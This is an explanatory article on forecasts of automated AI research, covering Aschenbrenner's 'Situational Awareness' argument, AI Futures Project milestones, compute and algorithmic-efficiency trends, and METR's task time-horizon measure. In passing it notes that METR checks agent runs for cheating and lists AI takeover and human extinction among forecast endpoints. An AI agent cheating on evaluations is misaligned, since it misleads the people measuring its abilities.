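# Forecasts of Automated AI Research and of the State's Role in Frontier AI

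## What is being forecast

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to take over the work of improving AI from engineers and scientists within a few years. They expect AI progress to speed up as a result, and some also expect governments, especially the US government, to take charge of the leading developers. Other forecasters think all of this is decades away, or accept only one part of it. They disagree about dates and probabilities, but much of the disagreement depends on which events the dates refer to.

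The three expectations became widely known together in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher then in his early twenties, had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he disputes that account. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, soldiers and business people use "situational awareness" to mean understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood AI this well, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies. He also founded an investment fund of the same name, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast. The fund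 borrowed heavily to invest in AI infrastructure. It managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost some $35 billion that month. The loss reflects share prices and debt, and is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right.

### Three claims in a chain

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs fit a large amount of data, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. A chatbot is a model that answers messages. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing whatever fails.

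*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do the job of an AI researcher, would arrive by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system, and Aschenbrenner expected the copies to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated that this would make algorithms at least 100,000 times more efficient. He also predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle what was coming.

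Each claim leans on the one before. Without automated researchers there is no army of copies to speed anything up, and without the speed-up the government has much less reason to act in the way he describes. The probability of the whole story is therefore a product:

P(all three) = P(research automated) × P(speed-up, given automation) × P(state control, given both)

If three steps have hypothetical probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps happen, the chance of the first two happening is 42% and the chance of all three is 21%. The full sequence can therefore be unlikely even when each step is at least 50% likely. Setting a deadline for each step lowers the probability further.

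The second and third factors have to be conditional probabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, runs thousands of simulations of AI progress with varying assumptions. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), 17% of simulations had a self-reinforcing speed-up at least as strong as the group had assumed earlier that year. Among simulations in which AI mastered coding by 2027, the share was 35%, because some assumptions that make automation arrive earlier also make its effects larger. A forecaster who used 17% instead of 35% in a calculation about early automation would get about half the correct answer.

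The 21% is the probability that events follow Aschenbrenner's route, not the total probability that the state takes control. A government might also seize an AI company after a cyberattack or during a war, even if no speed-up in AI research were expected. An objection to one step of Aschenbrenner's route therefore weakens the argument for the later steps but doesn't show that they won't happen.

### The milestones, in order

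"AI does AI research" is too vague to put a date on. The AI Futures Project has replaced it with an ordered series of milestones, most of which are defined by a hypothetical choice or trial.

The lowest rung is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The comparison is between two losses. A company can pass the test while its engineers are still useful, provided that losing the AI would hurt more. (The group's earlier forecasts used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, thirty times as fast and thirty times as many. A forecast for one is not a forecast for the other.)

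The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as the point at which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It improves on the automated coder mainly in research taste, which is skill in choosing which experiments to run and in learning from their results. For its simulations, AI Futures Project limits the coder to 5% of the company's computing power and the researcher to 1%, and requires the researcher to be able to do the coder's job as well. Without the limits on computing power, a system too expensive to use could count as reaching a milestone.

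Both of these milestones concern one line of work, whereas top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system qualifies if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely, though not necessarily all at once. A superhuman AI researcher might fail this test for a mundane reason, such as poor visual perception.

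At the top stands superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project turns "much better" into arithmetic. Measure skill in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population, counted from the median professional. The distance from the best human up to the superintelligence must then be twice the distance from the median professional up to the best human:

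s(superintelligence) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, superintelligence begins at twelve. Nobody in any real population is at twelve, so the figure depends on extrapolating the human scale far beyond the best human. The definition is exact, but it is hard to see how anyone would check directly whether a system meets it.

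AGI has no fixed place on this ladder. It usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level, but definitions vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term. When it uses AGI in its charts, it means TED-AI, which is a higher bar because the comparison is with top experts. Sarma and colleagues also describe an approach that scores AI systems on ten components of human intelligence taken from psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps.

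Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could in principle match every living expert and transform nothing for years, if its owner didn't release it or customers were slow to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to change society measurably. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

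A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the choice of target affects a forecast. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap, because the second question was about when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. The two questions describe nearly the same machine. Most respondents probably had no settled view, so their answers depended on the wording.

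Specialists mix targets too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018, but the November 2020 entry is his forecast of a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome, and the November 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that a "timeline" can count down to, including the arrival of a given capability, the point of no return, visible takeover by AI and human extinction.

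### A hard case

Suppose that a company's AI agents write nearly all of its code, while people still choose the experiments. Has the company automated AI research?

A company has reached the automated coder milestone if its AI agents could carry on without the engineers and do better than the engineers would without AI. The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of this. At a company where AI writes 95% of the code, the engineers might still specify the work, catch subtle errors and rescue projects when the agents get stuck. If output would collapse without them, the company has not reached the milestone.

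A company where people still choose the experiments may already have a superhuman AI researcher. The definition concerns what the AI could do, and the division of labour is only indirect evidence of that. People might keep choosing because the agents choose badly, in which case the milestone is still ahead. They might also do so out of habit, or because the company does not trust its agents with the decision. A proper test would let the agents choose the experiments for some months and compare the results with those of the best human researchers.

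The case also matters for the second claim, the speed-up. Suppose that half of a project's time goes into writing code and the other half into waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. Even infinitely fast coding would then only double the pace. To speed up further, the company would have to buy more chips or learn more from each experiment, which takes taste. Kokotajlo doubts that AI's coding ability and its taste will stay far apart for long. Under his settings in the December 2025 model, by the time AI makes coding about ten times faster, its taste equals that of the median researcher at an AI company. He offers this only as a reasonable guess.

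### How to read a date

A forecast worth having is a spread of probability over many years. Newspapers usually print one year, and it matters which one. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

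The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027, to which the forecaster gives a 20% chance. The median of the same forecast, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is in 2030.

The two differ because the distribution is skewed. A capability that doesn't exist yet can't arrive before today, so the early possibilities fall within a few years, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by five years or fifty. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder was extremely skewed. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

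The best-known forecast in the field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has often been misread because its mode was confused with its authors' medians. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises the scenario as going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. That was the authors' modal year, the one they thought single most likely. Their medians for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, and MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* adds that none of them put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%. By January 2026 the medians had moved to the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the old mode with the new medians or similar figures and reported the difference as a change of mind. The medians had moved by about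 two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, whereas measuring from the mode would make Lifland's shift look like more than seven years.

A scenario is also more specific than a forecast of any single date in it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, each building on the last, and described it as one of many possible futures. The probability of the complete story is the product of the probabilities of its many steps, each given the steps before it, so the story is very improbable even if every step is a sensible guess.

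Forecasts also differ in whether they come straight from a model or include the forecaster's own corrections. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, largely to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

Some forecasts are conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an overall forecast, a reader also has to judge how likely companies and governments are to slow development, and how much that would reduce the chance of arrival. If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown were 25%, the overall chance would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Arrival in 2027 would then be slightly less likely than not,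 with no change of opinion about the technology.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. Lifland and his co-authors want a slowdown and published their forecast partly to argue for one. If it happens and 2027 passes without the milestone, they will not have been wrong. If companies only delay a model for a few weeks and the milestone is still missed, the verdict will depend largely on the meaning of "substantial", which is best defined beforehand. Aschenbrenner's third claim raises a similar difficulty, because a government that took control of AI research could speed it up in a race with China, as he expects, or could itself cause the slowdown.

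## Effective compute and the step from chatbot to agent

Aschenbrenner arrived at 2027 by extending a few trends. In the opening essay of his series, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls the method "counting the OOMs", an OOM being an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. He counts orders of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains with ten times as much computation, and its methods need only a tenth as much for the same result, effective compute has grown a hundredfold. Counted in orders of magnitude, the two contributions add:

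growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

The argument goes like this:

1. The training compute of leading models grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three.
2. Better algorithms add about 0.5 orders a year more.
3. Each order of magnitude brings a dependable gain in ability.
4. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders, and OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
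5. By the end of 2027 effective compute should grow by another 3 to 6 orders, with a best guess of about 5, so a second jump of that size should follow.
6. Meanwhile "unhobbling", his word for removing the handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned, should turn the chatbot into an agent that can work alone for weeks.

A system that had made both moves could, he concluded, do the work of an AI researcher.

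### Training compute

For the first premise, Aschenbrenner used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Companies rarely disclose these figures, and the estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of five.

| Model | Training compute, in operations | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | about 2 orders |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 to 2 orders |

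GPT-4 took 2,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2. Most of the increase came from higher spending. Faster chips explain only a small part, since under Moore's law they improved by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. Aschenbrenner thought it very likely that by the end of 2027 a company would have a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars, with two orders more compute than GPT-4's. He thought it plausible that one would spend over $100 billion and gain three orders. He expected about two more from better algorithms, so his best guess of five in total requires the three-order increase in compute.

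He also expected growth in effective compute to slow. A cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion is near the limit of what anyone can pay for, and chips can be specialised for AI only once. By his count, effective compute would grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and by far fewer in each decade after that. If so, someone who doesn't know how many orders of magnitude AGI requires should still put much of the probability on this decade, and accept that if AGI doesn't come by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off.

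The first premise has held up for the field as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

### How fast algorithms improve

Aschenbrenner's best evidence for the second premise came from image recognition, where researchers publish their methods and the record is long. From that record he estimated a gain of half an order of magnitude a year, and he noted a similar but less certain estimate for language models. He also cited the price of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came close to GPT-4's performance at between a fifty-seventh and an eighty-fifth of GPT-4's original price. But he acknowledged that prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without training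 becoming cheaper.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the figures from Aschenbrenner's two main sources as halving times. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months in image recognition and every 8.4 months in language models. Both rates come to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which Aschenbrenner had rounded up slightly.

A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, and then fitted a simple equation:

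C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. The gain from compute alone, k, was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same recipe. It averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. This estimate depends heavily on k. One family of Meta's models implies a fourfold reduction a year and another implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

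Small experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, as the results roughly suggest, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or under 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

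One reason for the gap may be that algorithmic gains grow with computing scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the improvements behind an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. The gains measured separately multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the innovations together produced a gain of only 7.9-fold. Two changes whose benefit rises with the amount of compute accounted for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the historical improvement the team could reconstruct. The larger was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

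These results are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. If they hold at the frontier, the first two premises are not independent. The two trends can still be added together while both continue, but a company that stopped buying chips would probably see its algorithmic gains shrink as well.

### The limited supply of text

Aschenbrenner himself raised the most serious objection to extending the trend. Companies were running out of text for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but only about 30 trillion remain after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text brings almost no further benefit after about sixteen passes. Aschenbrenner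 wrote that "we'd plateau" without something new.

He replied that models make poor use of most of their training text. A person studies a hard mathematics textbook slowly, tries the problems, fails and tries again, whereas a model in training goes through each page once, quickly. Companies could let models practise on problems and learn from the results, or have them write new training material. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions against itself. He thought the companies would probably find an equivalent for language, but conceded "a very real chance things stall out".

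Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 offers a partial test. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining alone. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability given to the actual next token rose by about 2% a year at first and by about 17% a year later.

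Something like the plateau did occur at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering, which is close to the way past the plateau that Aschenbrenner had described.

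It is much less clear that a shortage of text caused the flat stretch or that relieving the shortage caused the recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The test text was also a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data. Patel and Han found that data was the main source of efficiency in small models, but they did not test whether text written by AI can extend the supply.

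### What an order of magnitude buys

The third premise has strong support if "gain" means better prediction. Aschenbrenner cites a consistent relation between effective compute and pretraining loss over more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Scores on practical tests often rise smoothly too, when plotted suitably.

To get from there to an AI researcher, he used school as a scale of human ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He called the comparison "difficult and flawed" but still informative, and it gives the forecast most of its intuitive appeal. He reckoned that AI was developing three times as fast as a child, so four more years would add about twelve years of development and take the high-school student to about thirty, old enough to have a doctorate.

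But nobody has measured the distances on this ladder, and test scores show how uneven the steps can be. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Each step took roughly two orders of magnitude more compute, yet the first added 11.5 points and the second 42.5. The exam has little room to measure further progress, because GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% and faulty questions make it impossible to get much beyond 93% honestly. A school leaver who becomes a researcher also acquires skills that no exam covers, such as judging which experiments are worth the money.

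Even when loss falls predictably, it is also hard to tell which skill models will gain next. When OpenAI released its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Aschenbrenner's extrapolation is good evidence that models would become much better by 2027, but weak evidence that they would be able to work as AI researchers.

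### Unhobbling

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. It may know how to solve a problem and still not solve it, much as a person would fail at hard mathematics if forced to blurt out the first answer that came to mind. Aschenbrenner lists several changes that had already helped, with a measure of each:

| Change | Reported gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | equal to a model over 100 times larger | raters' preferences |
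| Reasoning step by step | equal to over 10 times the compute | mathematics and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding, software that has a model plan, try and check | from about 2% solved to 14–23% | real software repairs |
| Longer context | from 2,000 tokens to over a million | text a model can take in at once |

The gains in the right-hand column can't simply be added up, because a rater's preference and a repaired program have no common unit. Aschenbrenner admitted that these gains were hard to place on the scale of effective compute, and left them out of his total of five orders of magnitude. His conclusion therefore depends on a step from chatbot to agent that he didn't quantify. If effective compute grew less than he forecast, a defender could always say that unhobbling had made up the difference.

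He said the agent would need to absorb a company's documents and history as a new employee does, operate a computer as people do, and think for far longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, equal to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would equal months. To estimate the value of longer thinking, he used a result from the board game Hex, in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude during training. If language models behaved similarly, four extra orders of magnitude of computation spent on thinking would be worth about three in training, though extending the Hex result to language models was a bold guess.

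Reasoning models soon tested it. OpenAI released the first, o1, within four months of the essay. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares a later reasoning model, o3, with the chatbot model GPT-4o. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the approaches that worked more likely.

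The scale built by Ho and colleagues allows a rough measure of this gain. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it and o3 scores 2.51. With their average k of 0.168, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 points, so the gap of 0.74 corresponds to about 1.9 orders of magnitude. Using the lowest and highest k for Meta's model families gives a range of 1.6 to 2.7. The conversion is crude, because k comes from models that don't reason at length and o3 also uses more computation for each answer. Still, it suggests that one round of unhobbling improved capability about as much as four years of growth in compute at Aschenbrenner's rate would.

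The change also seems to have sped up progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doubled its pace of improvement in late 2025.

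Agents arrived roughly on schedule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff copying snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then using agents that edited whole files, and by 2026 using agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The usual measure of this progress is now the length of the tasks that agents can finish. The lack of long-term memory, one of the handicaps on Aschenbrenner's list, has been harder to fix, and it was still among GPT-5's serious gaps in the scoring that Sarma and colleagues describe.

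### The sum with later figures

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). AI companies usually keep such figures secret. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. That limit is 2.5 times the high estimate of GPT-4's training compute and 12.5 times the low one, so these models used at most 0.4 to 1.1 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4.

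About 3.7 years had passed since GPT-4's release in March 2023. At half an order of magnitude a year, compute should have grown by 1.85 orders of magnitude. The table compares Aschenbrenner's rates with the Claude limit. It combines that limit first with the sixfold yearly gain in algorithms that Ho and colleagues found, and then with the older estimate for language models, about 2.7-fold a year.

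| Orders of magnitude since GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's rates | Claude, algorithms 6× a year | Claude, algorithms 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.85 | at most 0.4–1.1 | at most 0.4–1.1 |
| Algorithms | 1.85 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Total | 3.7 | at most 3.3–4.0 | at most 2.0–2.7 |

With the higher rate, the total is about what Aschenbrenner predicted, though compute has grown less than he expected and algorithms have improved more. With the lower rate, the total is one to two orders of magnitude short. The higher rate probably fits recent years better because it draws on newer models, but it also makes his forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. Ho and colleagues scored finished models, so their sixfold gain includes part of what he counted separately as unhobbling.

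Anthropic is only one company in the field, and its models may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations also allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the largest Claude models may well have used more, and guesses that the one due to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. That would be 1.6 to 2.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, close to the two that Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027. Moreover, his forecast was for clusters, and a company can use most of a huge cluster for experiments and for serving customers.

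If strong models need less compute than he assumed, more of the one-time growth in spending is still available, so the slowdown he expected after the early 2030s could start later or from a higher level.

His other technical forecasts have mostly done well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the evidence up to May 2026, credits him with foreseeing that models would think for longer and that electrical power, rather than chips, would be the main limit on construction in the United States. He also expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94.3% by May 2026. But the scorecard notes that a careful reader of chip-industry analysis could have worked out most of these forecasts in 2024.

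The most important prediction remains open until the end of 2027. The last stage of Anthropic's own timeline, in which agents build and train their successors, is dated "20XX?".

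## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

Aschenbrenner did not quantify the step from chatbot to agent. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has since published the best-known measure of it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure appeals to forecasters because research projects take people weeks or months, so they can ask when agents will complete tasks of that length. Some forecasting models use the time horizon as an input.

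### How METR measures it

METR's set of 228 tasks comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest amount to looking something up, and the hardest take a skilled person more than a working day. A program scores each result automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times.
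2. An agent attempts each task six times, with generally the same instructions and tools. METR's staff check the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

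ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Task length doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. It doesn't depend on the volume of work either, since METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

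An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Todd's figures, task length doubles about 3.8 times between the 80% and 50% horizons, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about 30%.

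Accumulating mistakes explain only part of this. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, not a fourteenth. The rest probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. A user who knows which tasks suit the agent can therefore do much better than 50%.

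### A trend that got faster

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that the trend might have sped up recently. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date.

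In January 2026 METR revised its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates the horizon would grow to about 3.6, 7 or 17 times its length in a year.

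Part of the change came from the tasks themselves. On the old set, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but slightly different in difficulty. The table gives its January estimates, with the ranges of uncertainty:

| Model | 50% horizon | Range |
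|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

A tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length, they found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have inflated the growth rate while models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range, but the pace held up afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that range, to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months.

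The growth rate is also more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's stronger experts worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

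### The tasks run out

METR estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time, which requires testing it on tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026, METR had few tasks that were long enough. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from about 12 to 14.5 hours, and Understanding AI gives METR's interval as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the length of task the model could complete half the time. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures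 of success to focus on.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing four people on a single task of one working month would take 668 hours of skilled labour, and some of the people would fail. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, again with estimated human times. Measurements for the longest tasks now depend on experts' estimates, which are less reliable than measured times.

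### Extrapolating to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 11.5 times the upper estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Growing by that factor takes about 3.5 doublings. Counting from February 2026, agents would reach month-long tasks in about 25 months (March 2028) if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in about 14 months (April 2027) if it doubles every four.

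The uncertainty about the length of tasks AI agents can complete now is as large as the growth needed to reach the target. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. If task length doubles every four months, reaching the target takes 20 months from the bottom of the interval and 5 months from the top.

Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back further. An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour needs 7.4 doublings to reach a working month at that success rate. This takes about 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which moves the date to the second half of 2028, or about 52 months if it doubles every seven, which moves the date to 2030.

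In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calculates that if the trend continues, agents will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. With his starting point of 12 hours, doubling every seven months gives those dates only if a week's work means all 168 hours in a week, which is about how many hours a person works in a month.

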